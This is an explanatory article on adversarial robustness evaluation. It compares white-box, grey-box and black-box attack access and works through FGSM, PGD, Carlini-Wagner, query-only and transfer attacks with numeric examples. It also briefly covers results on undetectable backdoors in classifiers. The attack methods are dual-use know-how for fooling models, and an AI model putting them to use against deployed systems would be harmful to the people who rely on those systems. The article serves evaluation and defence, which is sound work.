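# White-box adversarial attacks: what access to model parameters changes in robustness evaluation

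## Attacks, robustness and levels of access

A white-box adversarial attack uses a machine-learning model's parameters and internal structure to search for inputs that make the model err. A black-box attack searches without that knowledge, by sending inputs to the model and observing its outputs. Interest in both grew from about 2013, after groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy showed that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input could change the output of models that did well on ordinary data. Many of the people who now run such attacks are evaluators measuring how much an input can change before the model fails, and their results depend partly on how much of the model they can access.

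Random testing is bad at finding rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so they would hardly help distinguish that system from one that never fails, but someone who looks for the failure on purpose may find it.

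### What a robustness evaluation measures

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph or the income and debts of a loan applicant. Its parameters are the numbers that training sets, such as the weights of a neural network, and its architecture is how those parameters are arranged. Many classifiers compute a score for every label, often a probability, and return the label with the highest score, so the scores contain more information than the label alone.

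The gradient of a score is a list with one entry for each input number. Each entry gives the rate at which the score changes when that number rises slightly and the others stay fixed. If the score is 2x₁ − 3x₂, the gradient is (2, −3), so lowering the first number and raising the second lowers the score. Anyone who has the parameters of a neural network can usually compute its gradients directly, and most white-box attacks on networks use these gradients.

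Carlini and colleagues use "adversarial example" broadly, for any input designed to make a model produce a wrong output. Evaluations need a narrower definition, so they start from a natural input x and set a limit ε, called the perturbation budget, on how far it may move. The changed input x′ is adversarial if it stays within this limit and the model gets it wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular one, as when a malware author needs a detector to return "benign".

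An attack budget must specify how distance is measured. Suppose an attack changes one input number by 0.3, another by 0.4, and leaves the rest unchanged. The L∞ distance is the largest single change, 0.4. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The L0 distance is the number of values changed, 2. An L∞ budget therefore lets the attacker alter every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, while an L0 budget allows changes to only a few pixels, but by as much as the image format permits.

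None of these distances captures what a person would call a small change. Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020), in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, write that they know of no mathematical measure that accurately matches human perception of similarity. An attacker who alters malware only needs the program to keep doing its harm, however much it differs from the original. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on distance match real threats poorly, but defend them as a place to start. The definition is exact, and a model that fails under these small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, although a model that withstands them may still fail under realistic ones.

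For a single input, the minimal adversarial perturbation, r*, is the size of the smallest change that alters the model's decision. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, write it, for the L∞ distance, as

r* = min ‖δ‖∞ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y₀

where f is the classifier, δ is the change, and y₀ is the correct label, which the model gives to the unchanged x. Computing r* exactly is usually intractable for neural networks, so evaluators close in on it from two sides. A successful attack produces an actual error-causing input at some distance from x, and r* cannot be larger than that distance. A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size alters the decision, so r* cannot be smaller than that size. Suppose that for one photograph, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the best attack found an error at a distance of 0.05, and a verification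 program proved that no change smaller than 0.02 can cause one:

```
0         0.02                      0.05
|----------|-------------------------|---------------->  size of change (L∞)
 no error     r* is somewhere here      an error exists
 (proved)                               (an attack found it)
```

The evaluator knows that the model is safe on this photograph with a budget of 0.01 and unsafe with a budget of 0.06, but doesn't know whether it is safe with a budget of 0.03. A stronger attack might lower the upper bound on r* to 0.035, and a tighter proof might raise the lower bound. If the two bounds meet, the evaluator has the exact value of r*.

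A failed attack changes neither the distance within which a model is certified safe nor the smallest distance at which an attack is known to succeed. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) points out that failure at a given distance does not guarantee that the model is safe there, because the search may have missed an error. Certificates have the milder weakness of often being conservative, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, so a certified distance close to zero can reflect a loose proof rather than a fragile model.

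Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst change within the budget. For example, an evaluator tests a model on 100 photographs with a budget of 0.03. The model misclassifies 10 of them unmodified. An attack finds errors for 30 of the other 90 and certificates cover 40, leaving 20 undecided. True robust accuracy then lies between 40% and 60%. An evaluator who ran only the attack would report 60%, which is an upper bound. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls the undecided share the certification gap.

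### Decision trees and tree ensembles

Robustness evaluation also covers decision trees, which classify an input by comparing its features with thresholds. In a tree for loan decisions, the top node might send every applicant with an income of 30,000 or less to the left and everyone else to the right. The next node on each branch applies a threshold to another feature, such as debt, and this continues until the applicant reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The parameters are the feature and threshold at each node and the value at each leaf. All the inputs that reach a given leaf form a rectangular region called the leaf box. The output is constant inside that region and can jump at its edge. A tree's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide a gradient-based attack.

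A tree ensemble adds up or averages the outputs of many such trees. In a random forest, each tree is grown from a random sample of the data. In gradient boosted trees, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. In both, an input lands in one leaf of every tree. With two possible labels, Chen and colleagues describe the prediction as the sign of the sum of the leaf values. Suppose a loan applicant lands in leaves worth −0.6, +0.2 and +0.1. The total is −0.3, so the prediction is to refuse the loan. If a slightly higher income moves the applicant to a leaf worth +0.6 in the second tree, the total becomes +0.1 and the prediction flips. The same rise in income may cross thresholds in the other trees too, and these interactions make an ensemble much harder to analyse than a single tree.

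### What a tester can know

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) sorts attacks by the information each one needs. With one level added for a tester who knows the model's design but lacks its weights, the levels are roughly as follows.

| What the tester has | Usual attack | Common names |
|---|---|---|
| Final labels for chosen inputs | Decision-based | Black-box |
| Scores or probabilities for chosen inputs | Score-based | Black-box, sometimes grey-box |
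| Training data or a substitute model | Transfer | Black-box, sometimes grey-box |
| Architecture, training process and defence, but no weights | Transfer, from closely matched substitutes | Translucent-box, grey-box |
| All parameters | White-box | White-box, transparent, open-box, glass-box |

A decision-based attack uses only labels to find the boundary between one class and another. This can take up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). In a score-based attack, the tester estimates the gradient from how the scores change as the input changes. In a transfer attack, the tester trains or borrows a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and tries the result on the target.

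The rows are only loosely ordered by level of access. Mahmood and colleagues include an attacker who has the training data but cannot query the target, and so lacks even the labels in the top row. They also describe a mixed attack in which the attacker replaces the training data's original labels with labels obtained by querying the target, then trains the substitute on them. The substitute then imitates the target more closely, including its mistakes.

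The terms "white-box" and "black-box" come from software testing, where a white-box tester reads the source code and picks inputs that exercise particular paths through it, while a black-box tester works from what the program should do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explicitly follows that usage. The word "transparent" has the same origin, and *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, describes access to machine learning models as a range from full transparency to complete opacity. The analogy with source code is a little loose, because programmers can often tell what code does by reading it, but nobody reads a network's weights that way. Weights are useful to an attacker mostly because they can be used in calculations.

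Definitions of white-box access also differ. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes knowledge of the training data in its definition, and classes an attacker who has every parameter but no training data as grey-box. Ge and colleagues allow that a white-box attacker may not know how the training data were distributed. Their definition is more useful for error-causing inputs to a finished model, because the architecture and parameters already determine the model's output for every possible input. Training data may help the tester choose where to start, but they cannot change r*.

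### Three hard cases

Sources differ on how to classify access through an API (an interface through which outside programs send requests to a model) that returns a probability for each label. Mahmood and colleagues call an attack through such an API black-box, and NIST counts confidences as part of ordinary query access. Casper and colleagues class sampling probabilities as grey-box access because they give limited information about a system's inner workings. The difference probably comes partly from the models they have in mind. An image classifier's output is the probabilities themselves. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text and then draws one, so its users normally see the text but not the probabilities from the earlier step. If "white-box" means that the search uses the parameters, both APIs are black-box and the attack is score-based. An evaluator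 who writes only "black-box" omits whether the attacker had scores, which let a tester tell that a change brought the model nearer to an error even though the label stayed the same.

A model with open weights behind a secret input filter is harder to evaluate, because the tester has white-box access to the model but only black-box access to the deployed system, which consists of the filter and the model together. An attack on the weights gives an upper bound on r* for the model alone. To find out whether the attack also works on the system, the tester has to send the input through the filter, which may block it. Even then, as Casper and colleagues observe, black-box access does not let an evaluator study input or output filters separately from the rest of the system.

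Ge and colleagues describe such a case. MagNet, a defence for image classifiers, used extra networks to reject suspicious images and another to clean up the images that passed. Its designers evaluated it only against attackers who did not know it was there. Later researchers added a term for evading the detectors to the attack's objective, and the attack worked. Carlini and colleagues therefore want attacks to have access to the full defence, end to end. They allow a defender to keep some secrets, provided that each is easy to replace if it leaks and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Randomness drawn afresh for each input can qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction. It is doubtful that a trained filter meets either condition, since replacing it may require new training and an attacker can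 learn something about its decision boundary from every rejected input.

The remaining case is a tester who knows the training process but not the weights, which Ge and colleagues call translucent-box access. The tester knows the architecture, the defence, the training algorithm and the distribution of the training data, and can use the same recipe to train substitute models, which they call surrogates. Because training involves chance, the surrogates may resemble the target closely or hardly at all, and attacks built on them may not work on the target. Many authors would call this black-box access. Ge and colleagues object because the attacker knows how the target was built, and because a translucent-box attacker trains models while a black-box attacker sends a large number of queries. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, uses the wider term "grey-box"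 for an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

The distinction affects results as well as terminology. In the usual translucent-box test, the evaluator builds each attack on one surrogate and counts how often it fools the target. Ge and colleagues instead built attacks that fooled several surrogates at once, tested them on held-out surrogates, and used only those that passed. These attacks transferred at significantly higher rates. A defence that did well against attacks built on one surrogate may therefore have been tested only against weak attacks.

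### Why evaluators assume that the design is known

Letting a tester know the defence follows an old assumption in security, though it can seem unfair to the defender because a real attacker might not have that knowledge. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued for the assumption in 1883, and in 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder made it one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, under the name "open design" (passage reprinted in *Principles*, a university lecture on computer security; Levchenko, 2017). They wrote that a protection mechanism should depend on the possession of keys or passwords, which are easier to protect than the attackers' ignorance of the design. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check it before relying on it. They added that keeping the design of a widely distributed system secret is unrealistic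 anyway.

They also note in a footnote that people used to military security accept that a mechanism should not rely on ignorance, but would still keep the design secret because secrecy makes attacks harder and, especially, raises the risk of detection. This argument is reasonable for running a system but weaker for evaluating one, because an evaluator who relies on secrecy measures the attacker's ignorance along with the model. Carlini and colleagues apply open design to machine learning. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and they ask for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs against the specific defence under test.

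Taken strictly, open design would let a developer publish the architecture and training process but keep the weights as the secret key, and Ge and colleagues describe translucent-box evaluation as consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. However, weights make a poor key by the two conditions above. Replacing them means training the model again, and the mixed attack of Mahmood and colleagues shows that queries leak information about them. Another reason to give the evaluator full access is to test the system against the worst case. NIST gives this as the main reason for assuming full knowledge, which it calls a very strong assumption. The worst case for a given input is r*, which is a property of the model and does not depend on the tester's access. A tester with less access usually gets a looser bound on r*.

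## What parameters add that queries cannot

The minimal perturbation r* depends only on which label the model gives to each input, so one could object that a tester who can send enough inputs shouldn't need the parameters. Google made a similar argument in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act. According to Casper and colleagues, who call the claim unsubstantiated, Google claimed that methods such as input-output auditing would always verify an AI system's performance better than direct access to source code.

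Applied to robustness, the argument has four steps:

1. A model is robust around an input x if it gives the correct label to every input within the budget. These inputs form the "ball" around x.
2. A query reveals which label the model gives to one input.
3. Someone who queried every input in the ball would therefore know whether the model is robust there.
4. So the parameters are redundant.

The first three steps are correct, and the conclusion in step 4 would follow if testers could make every possible query, but they can do that only when the ball is small. Suppose a model refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of 41,000, and the tester wants to know whether changing the income by up to 500 could turn the refusal into an approval. If incomes are whole numbers, the ball contains 1,001 of them, and the tester can try them all. With ten such features, there are about 10³⁰ combinations.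 A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If each may stay the same or change by one brightness step in either direction, the number of possible images has about 71,800 digits.

### The finite-query argument

A finite number of queries in the ball cannot prove that a model is robust there, even if every query returns the correct label. Any point in the ball that the tester did not query has a region around it small enough to contain none of the queried points. An altered model could match the original everywhere except in this region, where it gives a wrong label. The two models answer every query identically, so any rule that leads the tester to declare the original robust will also lead them to wrongly declare the altered model robust.

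Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because both models give the same answers and so lead to the same choices. Random queries might land in the region, but the chance can be made arbitrarily small by making the region smaller. Without assumptions about the model, then, queries can find a failure but cannot prove that none exists.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, give a formal version. They consider a family of models, each of which labels exactly one point of the plane differently from all the others. The family is about as simple as possible by the usual measure of complexity, but the differently labeled point may not be among those the tester queries, whichever points the tester chooses. The result holds even if the tester only has to distinguish a failure inside the ball from a failure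 outside a slightly larger ball.

Ordinary accuracy is much easier to measure than robustness. About 18,400 random test inputs are enough to estimate any model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, because an error in a tiny region of the input space hardly affects an average. Robustness depends on the worst case, so one such error is decisive.

The qualifier "without assumptions" is needed because a tester who knows the right facts about a model can sometimes prove robustness from queries. Suppose that a model has two input features and a straight line separates its two labels. If the budget limits the sum of the sizes of the two changes, the ball of allowed inputs is a diamond. Any line that cuts into the diamond cuts off at least one corner, so queries at the centre and the four corners are enough to determine whether the model is robust, as Ashtiani and colleagues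 point out. If the budget is an L2 distance, the ball is a disc, and no finite number of queries is enough, because a line can cut off a thin piece of the disc between two queried points. A finite number is enough if the tester accepts a small tolerance. For example, a tester can distinguish "no error within 1" from "an error within 1.01" by querying the centre and the corners of a 23-sided polygon that fits between the circles of radius 1 and 1.01.

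A tester who has the parameters can compute the distance to the boundary exactly, without a tolerance. If the score is 2x₁ − 3x₂ and its sign determines the label, the distance from the point (3, 1) to the boundary is the score, 3, divided by √(2² + 3²), or about 0.83. An API that returned exact scores would also be enough, since three queries can recover the formula of a linear score with two features. For a model this simple, parameters add little to scores if the tester already knows that the score is linear. For most models, the parameters are usually the most reliable source of such knowledge.

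### Cost, proof and explanation

Access to parameters may change three separate things: the effort needed to find a failure, the ability to prove that there is none, and knowledge of why a failure occurs. Suppose the loan model is a decision tree with a leaf that, by some accident of training, approves incomes above 41,200 and up to 41,201, while all the neighbouring leaves refuse. A tester who tries incomes from 40,500 to 41,500 in steps of 10 makes 101 queries and misses this leaf. A tester who has the parameters can read the leaf's two thresholds directly from the tree.

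A lucky query could find any error that a white-box tester finds, so for finding failures, access to parameters only saves effort, though it can save a great deal. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models that misbehave on a small share of test inputs, and the same calculation applies to the inputs in a ball. If a share q of the inputs are failures, random testing needs roughly ln(1/η)/q queries to find one with probability 1 − η. In the earlier example of one failure in a billion, a 95% chance of finding one requires about 3 billion queries.

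Adaptive queries may be hardly better. Srivastava uses a random hash function to scatter the failures, so the answers to other queries give no clue to where the failures are. On average over such placements, m queries have at most an mq chance of hitting a failure, however cleverly the tester chooses them. This is a worst case, because the scores of most real models do contain clues, which score-based attacks rely on.

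Parameters also make it possible in principle to prove that no failure exists within the ball, which a finite list of answers cannot do. With a decision tree, the tester can list every leaf box that overlaps the ball, and if all of them refuse the loan, there is no failure (a later section extends this to ensembles). With a neural network, a verification program can use the weights to bound what each layer can output for any input in the ball. Such proofs may take too much computation to complete, or the bounds may be too loose to be useful. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that nobody had yet shown an exact method to work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values that a network computes).

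A tester limited to queries who happens to find the approval at 41,201 can try nearby incomes to work out roughly where it begins and ends. The tester still won't know whether the cause is one stray leaf or a wider fault, and a developer who sees only the failing input may fix only that input. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the black-box tests can change the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. They also argue that explanations based only on queries are often unreliable. Weights alone don't explain a network's behavior either, so researchers also need interpretability tools, which try to work out what the parts of a network do.

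There is still a good case for queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a discussion of AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit.

According to the 2024 paper, such audits require no knowledge of a system's inner workings, and their results accurately reflect how the system would behave in practice.

### Certificates from queries alone

Randomized smoothing looks like a counterexample to the finite-query argument, because it produces certificates from queries alone. It starts with any classifier f and builds a new one, g. To classify an input x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input number, over and over, and returns the label that f gives most often. Let p be the probability that f gives this label to a noisy copy of x. If p is above one half, Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the same label for every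 change with an L2 size below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.32. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker could use up this distance by changing a single value by 0.32 or 100 values by 0.032 each.

The proof considers the worst f compatible with p. Changing the input by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. This shift lowers p the most when the boundary of f is a flat plane perpendicular to δ, and p then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, p falls from 0.9 to about 0.81 after a change of size 0.1 and reaches 0.5 at 0.32, where the predicted label can change.

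Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. If 90,000 copies get the same label, the tester can safely assume only that p is at least about 0.897, which lowers the radius from 0.320 to about 0.316. Even if all 100,000 agree, the tester can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, or 0.95 here.

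The finite-query argument still holds for the original classifier f, which could mislabel a tiny region near x, or even x itself, with almost no effect on p. The certificate covers g and relies on the tester knowing exactly how g averages the answers of f, which is a very modest assumption about the structure of the system under test. The certificate is also statistical, so it has a small chance of error that a proof from the weights would not have.

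The distinction matters when somebody else runs the model. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to commercial image-classification services from Google, Amazon and others by placing a denoising network in front of each one. The paper states that this makes only the wrapped classifier robust, so the certificate does not protect a customer who sends images straight to the service.

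Access to the target's parameters helped even here. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Salman and colleagues certified 31% of test images at a radius of 0.5 when they trained the noise remover on substitute classifiers, and 33% when they used the target's own gradients. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images, the figures were 20% and 41%. Access to f could also enlarge the certificate for a given g. Cohen and colleagues prove that a tester who knows only p cannot certify a larger radius, so any improvement requires more information about f. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyses the gap between certificates based on noisy queries and the perfect certificate.

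### What the obfuscation result implies

Cryptographers have studied the related question of whether someone can publish a program in a form that reveals no more than queries to it would. An ideal obfuscator would rewrite any program in this way. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) proves that no such general tool can exist.

Barak and colleagues begin with two programs and two secret random strings, α and β, each of, say, 128 bits. Program C returns β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise. Program D takes another program's text as input and returns 1 if that program turns α into β. Someone who has both texts, however scrambled, can feed C to D and get a 1. Someone who can only send queries has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of hitting α with each guess, and can get a 1 from D only by writing a program that turns α into β. That person cannot distinguish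 C from a program that always returns zeros, while the person with the texts can do so at once. Having C's text helps because D can run it, which is impossible with a short list of C's answers. Barak and colleagues then combine the pair into a single program with the same property.

This refutes the general claim that an efficient tester can learn from queries anything they could learn from a program's text. It doesn't show that the weights of any trained classifier reveal something useful about r*. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and note that the difference disappears for functions that a tester can learn exactly from queries, such as the linear score above. Goldwasser and Kalai argue in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* that most programs of interest probably resist obfuscation too, but under a stricter definition of obfuscation.

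The result also doesn't imply that a tester with the full text can find every failure. Under suitable assumptions, cryptographers can write a program for a "point function", which gives an unusual answer on exactly one input, without revealing that input. The finite-query argument relies on this kind of isolated failure. A password check works similarly, storing a scrambled version of the password so that reading the program doesn't reveal what to type. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, even full parameters may not let an efficient tester distinguish a robust classifier from one with an adversarial example near every input.

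How much access to the parameters helps a defender depends on the kind of model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker alters a model so that it errs on a randomly chosen input but almost nowhere else. A defender with the complete model must decide whether a given input is the one that triggers the error. For decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, this takes about as long as running the tree once. For general circuits, a class broad enough to include neural networks, no efficient defence works in every case, under cryptographic assumptions.

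The proof for circuits uses a weaker kind of obfuscation that seems achievable. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* quotes the Ethereum co-founder as calling this obfuscation's running times "literally galactic". Ordinary training doesn't obfuscate a model this way, so the proof leaves open how much a tester can learn from a typical network's weights.

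## How gradients speed up the search in neural networks

A tester who has a network's weights can follow its gradient towards an input that causes an error. A linear model is the simplest case because its gradient is the same at every input.

### A linear model under three kinds of access

Suppose a loan model has three features, weights w = (2, −1, 4) and an offset b = −2. It approves an applicant if the score, 2x₁ − x₂ + 4x₃ − 2, is positive. An applicant with x = (1, 0.5, 0.2) scores 0.3 and gets the loan. Within an L∞ budget of ε, a tester who knows the weights lowers the first and third features by ε and raises the second by ε, since each of these changes lowers the score. Together they lower it by (2 + 1 + 4)ε = 7ε, the most that any change within the budget can. The score therefore reaches zero at r* = 0.3/7, or about 0.043, which the tester finds without querying the model.

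A tester who sees scores needs four queries to recover the same model. The model returns −2 for the input (0, 0, 0), so b is −2. It returns 0 for (1, 0, 0), which is 2 higher, so the first weight is 2. It returns −3 for (0, 1, 0) and 2 for (0, 0, 1), so the other two weights are −1 and 4. Recovering a linear model that takes colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels would take 150,529 queries.

A tester who sees only labels can't recover the weights, because doubling all of them along with the offset leaves every label the same. The distance to the boundary also stays the same, however (0.6/14 is still 0.043), so labels are enough to approximate it. The tester changes one feature at a time until the label flips, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the flip. For this applicant, the flips are 0.15 below x₁, 0.3 above x₂ and 0.075 below x₃. Each of these distances is the score divided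 by the size of a weight, so

r* = 1 / (1/0.15 + 1/0.3 + 1/0.075) ≈ 0.043

A tester who starts with changes of 1 in each direction and halves the interval ten times per feature needs at most 36 queries to find r* to within about 1%.

### Backpropagation to the input

A network's gradient differs from one input to the next, so the tester has to recompute it as the input moves. Backpropagation runs the network once, stores the intermediate values, and then works backwards from the score to the input. Here is a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

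```
h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁ − 0.1)
score = h₁ + 4h₂ − 0.4
```

For the input (0.5, 0.4), h₁ is 0.6, h₂ is 0 and the score is 0.2. The backward pass starts at the score, which rises by 1 for each unit of h₁ and by 4 for each unit of h₂. Because h₁ is positive, it changes by 2 for each unit of the first input and by −1 for each unit of the second. The expression inside h₂ is −0.2, so h₂ stays at zero when either input changes slightly. Multiplying the rates along each path and adding the results gives the gradient: 1 × (2, −1) + 4 × (0, 0) = (2, −1).

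Training uses backpropagation to work out how each weight affects the model's errors. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and continues the calculation back to the input. A single backward pass gives every entry of the input gradient, whether the input has two numbers or 150,528, and takes roughly twice as long as running the network once.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed in 2014, uses a single gradient:

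x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The loss L is a number that is high when the model does badly on the correct label y. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to y. The attack moves every input number by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear model, this is the best possible attack.

FGSM can fail on the small network above. Suppose a positive score is correct and the budget is 0.15. FGSM lowers x₁ to 0.35 and raises x₂ to 0.55. If the gradient had stayed the same, the score would have fallen to −0.25. But h₂ switches on along the way, and the actual score is 0.15, so the label doesn't change.

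Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the standard attack in 2017, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every input number by a small step η in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Return any number that has left its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. If a pixel started at 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and the step took it to 0.54, it goes back to 0.53. This is the projection.
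4. Repeat until the model makes an error or the steps run out.

With steps of 0.05, PGD lowers the small network's score to 0.05 and then to −0.1, producing an error at a distance of 0.1. The true r* is 0.2/3, or about 0.067, so even this successful attack gives a loose upper bound. Under an L2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself rather than its signs, and the projection shrinks any change longer than ε.

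PGD can also get stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss, so testers restart it from several random points and keep the worst result. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reports the effect of restarts on a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and was trained on attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. Under an L2 budget of 2.5, one run of PGD left an apparent robust accuracy of 69.2%, ten runs left 51.3%, and 100 runs left 36.0%. Even the last figure was much too high, because this network suffers from gradient masking, which the next section covers.

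The choice of loss also affects the search. When a network gives the correct label a probability close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Many attacks therefore use the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest other score, with both scores taken before the network converts them into probabilities. However, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the margin slowed their targeted attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. They suspect that the highest-scoring label other than the target kept changing, so that successive changes to the image cancelled out, and they used cross-entropy instead.

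Robust accuracy often means accuracy under PGD, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that such figures are particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation. Many evaluators now use AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020 with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a combination of two versions of PGD with different losses, an attack called FAB that looks for the nearest boundary, and the Square Attack, which uses only queries.

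White-box attacks take dozens of forward and backward passes per image. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out the FAB attack and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40. Its reported accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image models.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD looks for an error within a budget that the tester has chosen in advance. The attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017 looks for the smallest change that causes an error, so it gives an upper bound on r* for each input. Its best-known version uses L2 distance and minimises

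‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, m(x + δ))

In a targeted attack, m is the highest score among the other labels minus the target label's score. Once the target label has the highest score, the second term is zero and the attack only has to keep the change small.

The constant c determines how far the attack will enlarge the change to cause an error. In the linear loan model, m is the score, which starts at 0.3. With c = 0.02, the minimum is at δ = (−0.02, 0.01, −0.04), where the score is still 0.09, so the attack fails. Any c above about 0.029 moves the applicant to the boundary, at an L2 distance of 0.3/√21, or about 0.065.

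For a network, the tester doesn't know the right c beforehand, so the attack repeats the whole minimisation several times, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, it writes the pixel as (tanh(v) + 1)/2 and searches over v. These steps make the attack slower than PGD, but it gives a direct estimate of how far each image is from an error.

### Searching with queries alone

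A tester who has scores but no parameters can estimate one entry of the gradient by finite differences, which takes two queries, one with an input number raised slightly and one with it lowered slightly. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 numbers, so one complete gradient takes 536,406 queries, as Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) note in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. PGD needs a new gradient at every step. ZOO, an attack from 2017, reduced the number of queries per step by updating a few pixels at a time.

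Ilyas and colleagues use a cheaper estimate called natural evolution strategies (NES). Instead of changing one pixel at a time, the tester adds random noise u to the whole image, subtracts the same noise from the original, and compares the scores of the two results. With n such pairs, the estimated gradient is

g = (1/2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

where P is the probability of the target label and σ is the size of the noise. If adding a noise pattern raises P, the estimate moves towards that pattern, and if it lowers P, the estimate moves away. The tester then uses g in PGD as if it were the true gradient.

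Their experiments used 50 queries, or 25 pairs, for each estimate. In a space of 268,203 dimensions, 25 random directions capture very little of the gradient. The estimate is nearly at right angles to the true gradient, with a cosine of about 0.01. It still points slightly in the right direction on average, and the attack carries over part of each earlier step, which averages out some of the noise.

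The Square Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues uses random search and doesn't estimate a gradient. It first adds vertical stripes to the image, raising or lowering each colour value by the full budget. It then picks a random square, sets each colour channel inside it to the upper or lower limit, and keeps the change if the margin falls. The squares start at about 50 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image and shrink as the search continues.

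Square-shaped changes work well because the filters in an image network process small square patches. On an undefended ResNet-50, a common image network, the attack needed 73 queries on average. A version that changed the same number of scattered pixels, each in a random direction, needed 401. So part of a black-box attack's efficiency comes from general knowledge of how image networks work, which a tester can have without the target's weights.

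Attacks that use only labels work like the label-only search on the linear model, except that a network's boundary is curved. The Boundary Attack (Brendel et al., 2018) starts from an image the model already mislabels. It takes small steps along the boundary and towards the original image, keeping the label wrong. HopSkipJump (2019) first finds a point on the boundary by repeated halving. It then tries many small random changes to that point and uses the resulting labels to estimate which direction leads deeper into the wrong class. It steps in that direction, then returns to the boundary by halving again. Testers also run such attacks on tree models, as a later section describes.

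Ilyas and colleagues instead construct a score from the labels. They add noise to the current image 50 times and measure how highly the target label ranks on average. An image near the edge of the target region loses the label under noise more often than one well inside it. Each score takes 50 queries, so a gradient estimate based on 50 scores takes 2,500.

### Borrowing another model's gradient

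A tester can also avoid most queries to the target with a transfer attack, which uses the gradients of a substitute model. In 2016 and 2017, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues developed a version that trains the substitute on labels obtained from the target. They started with a small set of inputs, added new ones where the substitute's output changed quickly, queried the target for their labels, and retrained the substitute. Attacks on the finished substitute also fooled models trained with Google's and Amazon's machine-learning services.

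Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, also describe a weaker tester who can collect a target's inputs and outputs but can't choose the inputs. They compare this tester to a codebreaker who has some messages and their encrypted versions but can't have new messages encrypted. The tester can still train a substitute but would probably need many examples.

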